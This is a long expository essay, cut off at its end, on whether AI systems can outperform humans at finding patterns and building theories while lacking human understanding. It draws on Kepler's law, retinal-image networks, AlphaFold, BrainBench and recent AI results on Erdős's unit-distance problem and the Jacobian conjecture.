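# Whether AI can surpass humans at finding patterns and making theories while lacking some human understanding

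## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now contribute original results to mathematics and the natural sciences, but scientists and philosophers disagree about whether these systems understand anything. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), people working with AI have solved hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems since September 2026.

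People can confirm some of the new results without being able to explain them. The physicist Mario Krenn and two colleagues used AI algorithms to design gravitational wave detectors, which register ripples in space. Hundreds of researchers had spent twenty to thirty years on the existing designs. The algorithms produced more than a dozen that are, at least in theory, more sensitive. Anyone with the right software can calculate how well the new designs perform, but after half a year of analysis the team could not find the idea that made them work, as Krenn and Champion (2026) report in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*. Mathematics has a similar case. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, before anyone could explain the proof's new ideas.

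### Two separate claims

The question combines two claims. The first is that an AI system does better than people at some task, such as finding patterns or making theories. The second is that the system lacks something people have when they understand. Inferring understanding from success requires an extra premise, and so does inferring from missing understanding that the system cannot discover anything.

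A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any mathematician, and hardly anyone thinks it understands multiplication. So a system can outperform people while lacking some of their understanding. But it might also outperform them because it understands more, so success alone doesn't show that something is missing. Krenn's detectors are compatible with either possibility. The physicists' half-year of failed analysis reflects their own understanding and doesn't establish whether the algorithms understood anything.

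"Surpass" also needs a comparison, since beating one expert is different from beating a whole field with its instruments and libraries. A win at one task may not carry over to another. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. "Can" might refer to the systems of 2026 or to any system that someone could build, and the first claim is much stronger.

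### An example: the orbits of the planets

Take Earth's distance from the Sun as the unit of distance and Earth's year as the unit of time. Jupiter's distance is then 5.203 and its period, the time it needs for one trip round the Sun, is 11.86. The period has grown by more than the distance but by less than the distance squared, which would be about 27. Suppose that it grows as some fixed power *p* of the distance, so that 5.203 to the power *p* equals 11.86. Taking logarithms gives

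$$p = \frac{\ln 11.86}{\ln 5.203} = \frac{2.473}{1.649} \approx 1.50$$

Two planets are not enough to establish a rule, because some power will fit any two points. Mars provides a test. Its distance from the Sun is 1.524 astronomical units, and 1.524 to the power 1.5 is 1.88, which is its observed period in years. Johannes Kepler published this rule in 1619, and it holds for the other planets too.

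Kepler's rule is a *pattern*, meaning a regularity that lets us describe data more briefly than by listing it and predict better than chance. Anyone who has the rule can discard the column of periods and recompute it from the column of distances. A *prediction* is a claim about a case that wasn't used to find the rule, such as Mars in the calculation above.

Nothing in the pattern explains why the power is 1.5, rather than 1.4 or 2. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity does. On that theory the Sun's pull gives a planet at distance *r* an acceleration of *GM/r²*, where *M* is the Sun's mass and *G* is a constant of nature. A body that moves in a circle of radius *r* with period *T* needs an inward acceleration of *4π²r/T²*. Setting the two equal and solving for the period gives

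$$T = \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{GM}}\, r^{1.5}$$

The circle contributes one factor of *r* and the weakening of gravity contributes two more, so the square of the period grows as *r³*, which is why the period grows as *r* to the 1.5. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the period would grow as *r²*.

The same formula also applies to comets and moons. Comets move in long ellipses, and for these *r* is half the length of the ellipse. Halley's comet, with an *r* of 17.8 units, should return about every 75 years, and it does. For Jupiter's moons, *M* is Jupiter's mass instead of the Sun's, so they follow the 1.5 rule with a different constant. The theory also explains a small error in Kepler's rule, which gives Jupiter a period of 11.87 years instead of 11.86. Newton's full formula uses the mass of the Sun plus that of the planet. Jupiter's mass is about a thousandth of the Sun's, and including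 it shortens the period by about that difference.

The formula also applies to a situation nobody has observed. If the Sun had twice its mass, planets at their present distances would orbit √2 (about 1.41) times as fast, and Earth's year would last 258 days. Fitting curves to a table of the Sun's planets could never yield this answer, because the table contains only one value for the Sun's mass. A *theory*, then, is a set of general claims that explains why a pattern holds and implies what would happen under different conditions.

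Good prediction does not require a theory in this sense. The World Economic Forum's 2018 essay *What does artificial intelligence mean for the future of science?* recounts that astronomers predicted planetary motion rather well for more than a millennium with Ptolemy's circles upon circles, though they could not explain why the method worked. The essay challenges readers to say what more scientists should want if machines come to predict everything better than people do. Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle physics experiment and chemical reaction, and they hold that scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its answers.

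The example of the planets suggests part of a reply, since an oracle limited to experiments that people can run could not answer questions about a heavier Sun. If the oracle could answer those questions too, it would be much harder to say what it lacked, as opposed to what its users lacked.

### Knowledge and understanding

Philosophers have traditionally analysed *knowledge* as true belief with a good justification, though many now add further conditions. A person can know a single fact, such as Jupiter's orbital period of 11.86 years, from a reliable almanac and know nothing else about Jupiter. *Understanding* involves connections between facts. Someone who understands why something is so grasps its reasons or causes, and shows this by explaining it, drawing consequences and handling new cases. For example, someone who understands why Jupiter's orbit takes so long can work out, without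 doing any arithmetic, that a heavier Sun would shorten the period.

People often pass on knowledge by testimony. If a friend who has checked the timetable says that the train leaves at 4:15, the listener now knows it too. Understanding seems harder to pass on. Suppose a reliable teacher tells a student that a planet's orbital period grows as the 1.5 power of its distance from the sun because gravity weakens with the square of distance. This is true, and the student believes it, but may have no idea what would happen if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead. The student knows both facts and can repeat that one explains the other, but does not grasp how.

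Several of the philosophers covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) think there is a reason for this. Linda Zagzebski holds that a person can only grasp something first-hand, not through someone else. Alison Hills reaches a similar conclusion by treating understanding as an ability. Nobody learns to swim by hearing a true report about swimming, and nobody learns to infer effects from a cause that way either.

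On the other side, Stephen Grimm uses a good counterexample to argue that understanding can pass from one person to another about as directly as knowledge does. One person asks why another is late, is told "traffic", and now understands. Grimm had already argued in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (2006) that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Believing is first-hand too, since nobody can believe a thing on another's behalf, yet knowledge still spreads.

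But the traffic example works because the listener already roughly understands how traffic delays people. Both sides can accept that the listener has to have or build the rest of the structure, and their remaining dispute is partly about whether to call the result "transmission". This much agreement is enough to make sense of Krenn's detectors. A machine can give people a result and good grounds for believing it, while they still have to work out why it holds.

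Understanding why is only one of the things a machine might lack. The candidates are these:

- Understanding why is the grasp of reasons or causes, as in the case of the planets.
- Grounding is the connection between a symbol or internal state and the things it is about, such as the connection between the word "Jupiter" and the planet.
- Experiential understanding is knowing what it is like to have an experience, for instance to see red or to grieve.
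- Interpretive understanding, which the German tradition calls *Verstehen*, is making sense of people's actions from their own point of view.
- Judgement of significance is the capacity to tell which questions, concepts and results are worth pursuing.

A system could have some of these and not others. We need to ask of each one whether present or possible systems lack it, and whether discovery depends on it.

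### Language models and proof assistants

Two kinds of software matter most here, and they work in nearly opposite ways.

A *large language model*, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a neural network, which is a program that turns an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable numbers. Developers begin with those numbers set more or less at random. They cut a huge body of text into short pieces, feed the network a passage, and have it compute a probability for every piece that could come next. A training procedure then adjusts each number slightly to make the piece that actually follows more probable. After repeating this over trillions of pieces, the network can continue text well. Developers usually then train the model further by having it produce many attempts at a task, which people or automatic checks score, and making attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This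 further training is how models learn to work through long problems and use tools.

Nobody writes Kepler's rule into the network. If the training text contains Jupiter's orbital period, the network could learn to predict it by storing the figure, by raising Jupiter's distance from the Sun to the power of 1.5, or by something closer to Newton's derivation. Training rewards correct predictions of the next piece of text, however the network makes them. So a correct answer about Jupiter is weak evidence of which method the network uses, and a correct answer about an unfamiliar solar system is better evidence.

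A *proof assistant* is a program that checks a *formal proof*, meaning a proof written out so fully that software can inspect every step. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes two layers in Lean, the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. A large outer layer translates what the author wrote, shortcuts included, into a minimal logical language. A small program, the kernel, then checks the translation step by step and rejects anything that does not follow. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can check whether the accounts balance without knowing the business.

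The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of them in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers therefore recommend running a proof through several independently written checkers, in the hope that they do not share a mistake.

Even a perfect checker confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the problem everyone cared about, as the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) points out. The checker also does not assess whether a theorem is worth having. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich gives the example of 17 plus 18 equals 35, which Lean will certify just as it would any other theorem.

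A language model and a proof assistant can together easily produce knowledge without understanding. The model can generate thousands of flawed arguments, but the proof assistant rejects them, and any argument it accepts is correct whether or not a person has followed it.

### The possible answers

Nothing may be lacking. On the *ability account*, understanding consists in having certain abilities. Someone who holds this view can conclude that a system understands orbits as a physicist does if it derives the 1.5 rule, explains the power, handles a comet and gets the case of the heavier Sun right. On this view, the pocket calculator fails to understand multiplication because it can do so little else with it, not because it is a machine.

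Another possibility is that AI lacks some human understanding but doesn't need it to make discoveries. Kepler found his rule without knowing Newton's law of gravity, and Krenn's algorithms found better detectors whether or not they understood anything. If discovery is mostly search plus a reliable test of the results, an AI that searches well and has a good test may be able to make discoveries without that understanding.

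A third possibility is that AI lacks some human understanding and that this limits what it can discover, perhaps in ways that ordinary tests miss. Astronomers looked for unseen planets because they trusted a law that also applied to bodies nobody had observed. A system with only a table of data and a curve fitted to it would do just as well on the known planets, but would have had no reason to look for others.

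Finally, the answer may differ by kind of understanding. Working out the period of a comet does not seem to require knowing what red looks like, but a theory of mourning might well be worse if its author had no idea what grief is. If so, the question needs a separate answer for each kind of understanding, and possibly for each field of research.

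## Finding patterns and combining knowledge across fields

A computer might be better than people at finding patterns because it works faster, handles more variables at once, has read more, or draws better inferences from the same material. The first three advantages are easy to confirm, but they do not imply the fourth, which is what people usually mean when they call a machine smarter.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises it, a *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together and is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals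 cannot.

An AI system that has read a million papers is most like a large group of people who have divided the same papers among themselves. Its ability to handle many variables at once is harder to classify. Checking a thousand variables one at a time only takes speed, but some patterns appear only when all thousand are considered together, and nobody can hold a thousand numbers in mind.

Speed does not imply quality. If a doctor always overlooks a certain sign of disease, a copy of her running a thousand times faster will overlook it in a thousand times as many scans. Adding more minds can help, but only if they make different mistakes. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if they all learned the same wrong thing from the same textbook, the majority will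 do no better than any one of them.

Bostrom thinks each type of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. For instance, a fast mind could spend its extra time designing a better mind, though this wouldn't improve the fast mind's own inferences in the meantime.

### What makes a pattern real

A system that reports more patterns than people do is only better if those patterns are real. In *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". His examples are grids of 900 dots, each black or white. Sending a grid dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for the color of each dot. Dennett printed black bars on the grids at regular intervals and then added random errors. Most of these grids can be sent in fewer bits by giving the rule for the bars and listing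 the exceptions.

The saving depends on the number of errors. If a fraction *q* of the dots are wrong, the most efficient way of recording the exceptions takes on average about

$$900\,\bigl[-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)\bigr]\ \text{bits}$$

plus a few more to state the rule. With 1% errors this comes to 73 bits. With 25% errors it is 730, and with 50% it is the full 900, so the pattern has gone. Prediction gets worse at the same time. Someone who knows the rule will guess a dot's colour correctly 99% of the time in the first grid, 75% in the second and 50% in the third. Compression and prediction go together in this way quite generally, which is why training a language model only to predict text also makes it pick up patterns in what the text is about.

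Real patterns can be invisible to people. Dennett points out that if we rewrote one of his striped grids as a string of base-16 digits, a reader would struggle to tell it from a random string, although it would contain the same data as the grid. Creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that we miss. So it wouldn't be mysterious if a machine found a regularity that no person had noticed.

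### A pattern that ophthalmologists had missed

Ophthalmologists have examined the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, since the mid-1800s without knowing that a photograph of it reveals the patient's sex. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups. If we pick one man and one woman at random, the network gives the man's photograph the higher "male" score 97% of the time. This figure is called the *area under the curve*, or AUC, and guessing would give 50%.

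The network had 22 million adjustable numbers, and training changed them to reduce the error in its predictions of the patients' recorded sex. Nobody specified features for it to measure, such as blood vessels, so training built the calculation from whatever combinations of pixels reduced the error.

This procedure can combine clues that are nearly worthless individually. Suppose a measurement of the eye differs between men and women by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a tenth of the typical spread within each sex. That measurement alone gives an AUC of only 53%. If a network combines *n* independent measurements like this, the distance between the sexes grows with the square root of *n*, so about 700 of them give an AUC of 97%. Nobody knows whether the signal in the retina is spread out this way, but if it were, a doctor looking for one telltale sign would never find it.

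Korot, Pontikos and colleagues repeated the result in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), with an AUC of 0.93. They used software that lets clinicians train a network without writing code. The network was still right 77% of the time on photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to assess.

The amount of training data strongly affects how well a network can identify a person's sex from a retinal photograph. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues list an AUC of 0.73 for a network trained on 3,306 photographs, 0.93 for Korot's, trained on 173,819, and 0.97 for Poplin's, trained on 1.78 million. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. An ophthalmologist who sees twenty patients a day, 220 days a year, will have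 examined 88,000 people after twenty years, slightly more than the 84,743 whose photographs were used to train Korot's network. She also knows every patient's sex, but because she is looking for disease, she never guesses it from the retina and checks whether she was right.

Perhaps, then, people could learn the pattern if someone pointed it out. In 2023 Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried this in four steps:

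1. They trained a network to tell male from female retinas.
2. They made heat maps of the regions that mattered most to its output, and used these to come up with 14 possible differences between the sexes.
3. They measured all 14 on a new set of 100 photographs, and nine showed a significant difference.
4. They measured those nine on another 400 photographs, and five held up.

Male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and branching points. Their vessels also covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was darker. The team then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists in a brief training session. The ophthalmologists had done no better than chance at telling male eyes from female ones beforehand, and they did significantly better afterward.

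So part of the network's advantage was that it searched where nobody had looked, and people could learn from the result afterwards. It is less clear how much of the original pattern they have learned. Heat maps show which region matters but not which of its features matter, and Poplin and colleagues made theirs with separate, smaller networks, not the ones that scored best. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a paper from the Kumejima study, still describes the features behind the 97% figure as elusive.

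The network's ability differs from human ability in quality in Bostrom's sense, not only in speed, because his definition concerns what humans can do in practice. In principle, a person with enough paper could do the network's calculation by hand. But using each of its 22 million numbers just once, at one per second, would take 255 days for a single photograph, and the real calculation uses many of them repeatedly. The ability is still very narrow.

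### Shapes without a theory of folding

The retinal result had no obvious use, but AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, finds patterns that biologists had wanted for decades. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence.

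The network gets one of its main clues from evolution. If two distant parts of the chain touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes along with a compensating mutation in the other. By comparing versions of the protein from many species, the network can estimate which parts lie close together. It learned to turn such clues into a shape by training on structures that experimenters had already measured.

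In *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe AlphaFold 2 as an oracle much like the one Krenn and Champion imagined, but limited to the shapes of proteins. They credit it with superhuman accuracy but say that it cannot directly contribute to the theory of protein folding. They also cite the biochemist Alan Fersht, who pointed out that predicting a protein's final structure is a different problem from working out how the chain folds into it. AlphaFold was trained to get the final structure right, and a chain could reach the same structure in many ways.

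An opinion piece, The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, goes further and argues that AlphaFold "replaces the step where understanding would have happened". According to the piece, a theory that a scientist can use has to be short enough for her to hold in her head and work out what follows from it. A network has no such limit, so it might compress the data enough to predict well but still far too little for anyone to read. Kepler's pattern fitted on one line, which gave Newton something definite to explain. AlphaFold gives people predictions, but the pattern that generates them is spread over millions of numbers.

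AlphaFold's accurate predictions of final protein shapes don't show whether it contains something like a theory of folding that nobody can read, or no theory at all.

### Connecting papers that nobody has read together

Some patterns go unnoticed because the evidence for them is spread across separate fields. In the 1980s Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called such patterns "undiscovered public knowledge". His best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels narrow in the cold and the fingers turn white and numb. Medical papers on Raynaud's reported that patients' blood tended to be unusually thick and its platelets prone to clump. Papers on nutrition reported that fish oil made blood less thick and platelets less prone to clump. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson read both sets of papers and proposed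 in 1986 that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In a small controlled trial reported by DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah in 1989, fish oil helped patients with the primary form of the condition tolerate cold, but not those whose symptoms came from another disease.

The general form of the method is that one paper links A to B, another links B to C, and nobody has put them together to get A and C. No single step requires genius. The difficulty is the number of possible combinations. A collection of *n* papers contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a million papers make

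$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 999{,}999}{2} \approx 500\ \text{billion pairs.}$$

Someone who checked one pair per second without sleeping would need about 16,000 years.

Instead of checking every pair, Swanson could start from Raynaud's, look up what it was linked to, look up what those things were linked to, and drop anything researchers had already connected with Raynaud's. Computers are very good at this. But if each topic has links to 100 others, two steps lead to as many as 10,000 candidates, and most of them are worthless. Two real links also don't guarantee that changing the first thing will change the last. Umbrellas are linked to rain, and rain is linked to car accidents, but banning umbrellas would not make the roads safer. With fish oil, there was a reason to think that changes in the blood would affect Raynaud's, because thick blood and clumping platelets plausibly make it harder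 for blood to get through narrow vessels.

A language model combines papers in another way. Training on a paper about fish oil changes the same set of numbers as training on a paper about Raynaud's, so both can affect a later prediction even if nobody names the link between them. The model has in effect read far more than any scientist could. To test whether it has combined what it read, we can ask it to predict results that were not in its training data.

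### Tests against experts and against physics

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test called BrainBench. They took 200 summaries of recent neuroscience studies and made a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different outcome. For example, one version might say that a drug increased activity in part of the brain, while the other says that the drug reduced it. The test is to pick the version that reports the actual result.

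The language models averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for the 171 neuroscientists who took part and 50% for guessing. Human accuracy rose to 66.2% when only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the question were counted.

The models did not argue for their answers. Luo and colleagues measured how surprising each version was to the model, using a quantity called *perplexity*. If a text has *N* pieces and the model gave them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*<sub>N</sub>, then

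$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\,b}, \qquad b = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p_i$$

where *b* is the average number of bits that it would take to store each piece using the model's predictions. If every piece had a probability of one in eight, *b* would be 3 and the perplexity 8. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. This is very close to Dennett's test, because the model "chooses" whichever version it could compress more.

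The models may have simply memorised the published summaries. To test this, Luo and colleagues looked for passages that an ordinary program compresses poorly but the model predicts well, which is a sign of memorisation. They found this sign in the Gettysburg Address but not in BrainBench. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because for models with known training data, the measure also failed to distinguish scientific papers in the training data from papers outside it. It is more convincing that the models did no better on studies from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early studies had had more time to leak into the training data.

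The models did much worse when they were given only the altered sentences, without the background and methods. This suggests they were using the description of the experiment, not just detecting odd wording.

The difficulty of a question for a model was also only weakly correlated with its difficulty for human experts (0.15), while the correlation between one model and another was 0.75. This makes it unlikely that the models were answering questions the way neuroscientists do, only faster. In a later experiment, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), researchers trained models on scientific text in reverse order, which no person could learn from comfortably, and these models also excelled at BrainBench. The researchers conclude that language models are general pattern learners whose success doesn't depend on the input being structured like human language.

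BrainBench compares models with individual experts, though, not with neuroscience as a whole. A vote among many experts might have done considerably better than 63.4%, as long as they didn't all make the same mistakes. People had also already designed the studies and written the two possible results that the models chose between. The models tested are now old, and some with only 7 billion parameters performed about as well as larger ones, so the result is weak evidence of how well the systems of 2026 would do.

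In weather forecasting, AI can be compared with a theory instead of with people. Conventional forecasts start from the current state of the atmosphere and apply the equations of physics. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2025), Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network called GenCast on weather records from 1979 to 2018 without giving it those equations. GenCast was more accurate than the main 15-day forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 97.2% of 1,320 measures, such as temperature at a certain height some days ahead.

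A pattern finder can therefore make better predictions than a good theory. GenCast still depended on theory for its data, however. Its network contains no physics equations, but it was trained on records in which a physics-based model had filled the gaps between observations from weather stations and satellites.

### Accidental cues

Critics object that these systems often exploit cues that correlate with the right answer in the data but have little to do with the question. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. Such a system can score very well until it encounters cases where the cue no longer predicts the right answer.

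*Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* describes a network that seemed able to estimate a patient's testosterone level from retinal photographs. The researchers suspected that it was detecting sex instead, so they also trained networks on women only and on men only. They concluded that the testosterone network was predicting sex.

Such a score can be misleading. Suppose that men average 12 units of testosterone with a standard deviation of 4, and women average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a group with equal numbers of each, a system that correctly identifies everyone's sex and answers 12 for every man and 1 for every woman will account for 79% of the variation in testosterone. It will account for none of the variation among men, which is what a doctor treating a man with low testosterone would want to know.

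Not every drop in accuracy is due to a shortcut. Korot's network was right 86.5% of the time on photographs from the source it had trained on, but only 78.6% on photographs from an eye hospital. Among the hospital's patients, its accuracy was 85.4% for those without disease at the centre of the retina and 69.4% for those with it. Disease therefore seems to explain most of the drop, rather than reliance on some quirk of the original cameras, perhaps because it damages the part of the retina that carries the signal. Even training on hospital patients doesn't necessarily restore the accuracy. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used 135,667 photographs from a mixed clinical population and reached an AUC of only 0.80.

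Defenders of these systems reply that people take shortcuts too. Students who don't know the answer to a multiple-choice question pick the longest option. Expertise can also depend on familiar conditions. Dennett mentions that expert chess players can recall where all the pieces are in a real game after a glance, but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. Their memory relies on regularities of normal play, just as Korot's network relied on regularities of healthy eyes.

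The reply is fair, but it leaves open who notices the shortcut. The difference between male and female retinas that Poplin's team discovered when predicting sex became a problem when other researchers wanted to predict testosterone. A high score on patients of both sexes doesn't show whether a model has made a discovery or relied on a shortcut. The testosterone researchers caught the problem because they already knew that men have far more testosterone than women, so they knew which comparison to make.

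## Producing new theories and proofs

GenCast and the retinal networks predict well, but they don't produce a law, a hypothesis or a proof that scientists could write down and argue about. Other AI systems do. How impressive their results are depends on how much of the work people had already done. Astronomy has examples of four achievements, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. *Fitting numbers* means working out the unknown quantities in a law that people already have. An astronomer who knows Newton's formula and times one of Jupiter's moons can solve for Jupiter's mass.
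2. *Finding a law* means working out how given variables depend on each other. Kepler had tables of distances and periods and found the power of 1.5 that connects them.
3. *Forming a hypothesis* means explaining something puzzling with existing concepts. Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and in 1846 Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the place he had calculated.
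4. *Inventing concepts* means coming up with the terms of the explanation too. Einstein explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit by the curvature of spacetime, which has no counterpart in Newton's theory.

The boundary between forming a hypothesis and inventing concepts is blurry. Einstein took the mathematics of curved space from Bernhard Riemann, so one could describe general relativity as an extremely good combination of old and new ideas. Mathematicians now disagree in a similar way about what AI systems have done.

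### Searching for a law

Computers have been finding laws in tables of data for decades. The usual method, *symbolic regression*, searches for the formula itself instead of only adjusting the numbers in one. A common version works like this:

1. A person chooses the variables and the allowed operations, such as addition, multiplication and square roots.
2. The program generates a few hundred short formulas at random.
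3. It scores each formula by its error on the data, plus a penalty for length.
4. It discards the worst formulas and makes new ones by altering the best or swapping pieces between them.
5. It repeats the scoring and altering many times, then reports the best formula it has found at each length.

Suppose one of the random formulas for a planet's period is *r* × *r*, where *r* is its distance from the Sun. That gives Jupiter a period of 27.1 years, which is far too long. If the program changes one *r* to √*r*, the formula gives 11.87 years, and the program has found Kepler's rule.

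The penalty for length matters because long formulas can fit almost any data. A quadratic formula has three adjustable coefficients, enough to match the orbital periods of Earth, Mars and Jupiter exactly. But that quadratic gives Neptune a period of 254 years, and the true period is 165.

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, does something similar with computer programs, using a language model to make the alterations. Duede and Friedman describe its work on bin packing in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*. The task is to pack items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, placing each item as it arrives, without information about later ones. One standard rule puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least room. After about a million rounds, FunSearch had a new rule that packs tightly but avoids leaving gaps too small to use. People had chosen the problem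 and written the program that scored the answers.

### Choosing between explanations

Scientists often have no score for a hypothesis as definite as the number of bins. They rely on *inference to the best explanation*, a name the philosopher Gilbert Harman introduced in 1965. They list the hypotheses that would explain the evidence and conclude that the one that explains it best is probably true. The best explanation is usually one that fits the evidence closely, needs few extra assumptions and agrees with what people already know.

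Astronomers had other explanations for Uranus's orbit, such as gravity working differently at great distances. But an unseen planet explained both the size and the direction of the errors without new physics. Le Verrier later reasoned the same way about Mercury, whose orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and in 1859 he proposed a planet called Vulcan close to the Sun. Vulcan doesn't exist, and the true explanation was curved spacetime, which nobody could have proposed at the time. The best explanation on a list can still be false if the true one isn't on it, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls the problem of the *bad lot*.

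A language model trained on a whole literature can add candidates to the list. Somebody has to test the candidates to find out whether the model also ranks them well.

### The unit-distance problem

One of the best documented AI results in mathematics concerns a question that Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If we place *n* points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs. Erdős did better by using a longer distance within the grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65, compared with four at distance 1. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances and gives about 8*n* pairs. Using larger and larger numbers in place of 65 makes the count grow slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better,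 meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs is below *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> once *n* is large enough.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The points of Erdős's grid are the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. These numbers form one of many number systems that mathematicians study in algebraic number theory. Each system has a *degree*, the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its numbers. Erdős's system has degree two.

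The natural way to generalise the grid is to pick another number system and take more and more points from it. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, Will Sawin shows that this gives Erdős's old bound again, whichever system one picks, which would have discouraged anyone who tried it. The model instead took points from a region of fixed size and let the degree of the number system grow without limit.

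Here is a simplified version of why that works. Let *f* be half the degree, and suppose that the construction gives *n* = *C<sup>f</sup>* points, each with about *B<sup>f</sup>* others at distance one, where *B* and *C* are fixed numbers above 1. Then

$$\text{number of pairs} \approx \tfrac12\, C^f B^f = \tfrac12\, n^{1+\delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\log B}{\log C}$$

and δ stays the same however large *f* becomes. The difficulty is to show that suitable number systems of ever higher degree exist, and number theorists already had tools for that.

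OpenAI says the model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics, and that it solved the problem autonomously when the company tested it on a collection of Erdős problems. Alon and colleagues, nine mathematicians outside the company, confirmed the proof and simplified it. They report that the model generated the mathematics in one go and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The model's proof gave no value for δ. The simplified version gives about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, and Sawin has since raised this to 0.014. It is harder to check how the model arrived at the idea. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, outside experts saw only an edited version of its reasoning.

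The number systems and the theorems about them already existed, so this result belongs with forming a hypothesis from known concepts. The mathematicians who studied it differ on how much credit that deserves. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that AI models can have original, ingenious ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who wrote the commentary would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and asked them to look for one. But nobody had a reason to assemble them, since most people believed the conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample. He considered letting the degree grow but found the idea intimidating, and he warns that finished proofs always look more obvious than they were.

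Timothy Gowers suggests a way to make this disagreement more precise. He would measure a proof's difficulty by the shortest hint that would let experts reconstruct it. If the hint is *k* bits long and the experts then need time *t*, the difficulty is something like

$$2^k + t$$

because without the hint they could try all 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible hints. A 10-bit hint is one of 1,024 possibilities, while a 40-bit hint is one of about a trillion. "Look for a counterexample" might take one bit, though Gowers would count it as more because it was so surprising. He guesses that the whole hint for the unit-distance problem is fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture would need a much longer one. He admits that he is "speculating wildly". If he is right, the model had an advantage because it knew a great deal of mathematics and could afford to spend time on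 unlikely ideas.

A second system may have found the same route. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a group of AI agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no internet access, produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure. But the researchers ran the system after OpenAI's announcement and already knew the answer, so this is weaker evidence than if they had not known it.

### The Jacobian conjecture

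In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns *polynomial maps*, which compute new coordinates for a point using only addition and multiplication. The *Jacobian determinant* of a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If this is the same nonzero number everywhere, one can reverse the map within a small enough neighbourhood of any point. According to the conjecture, another polynomial map could then reverse it everywhere.

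Alpöge's map is short enough to print:

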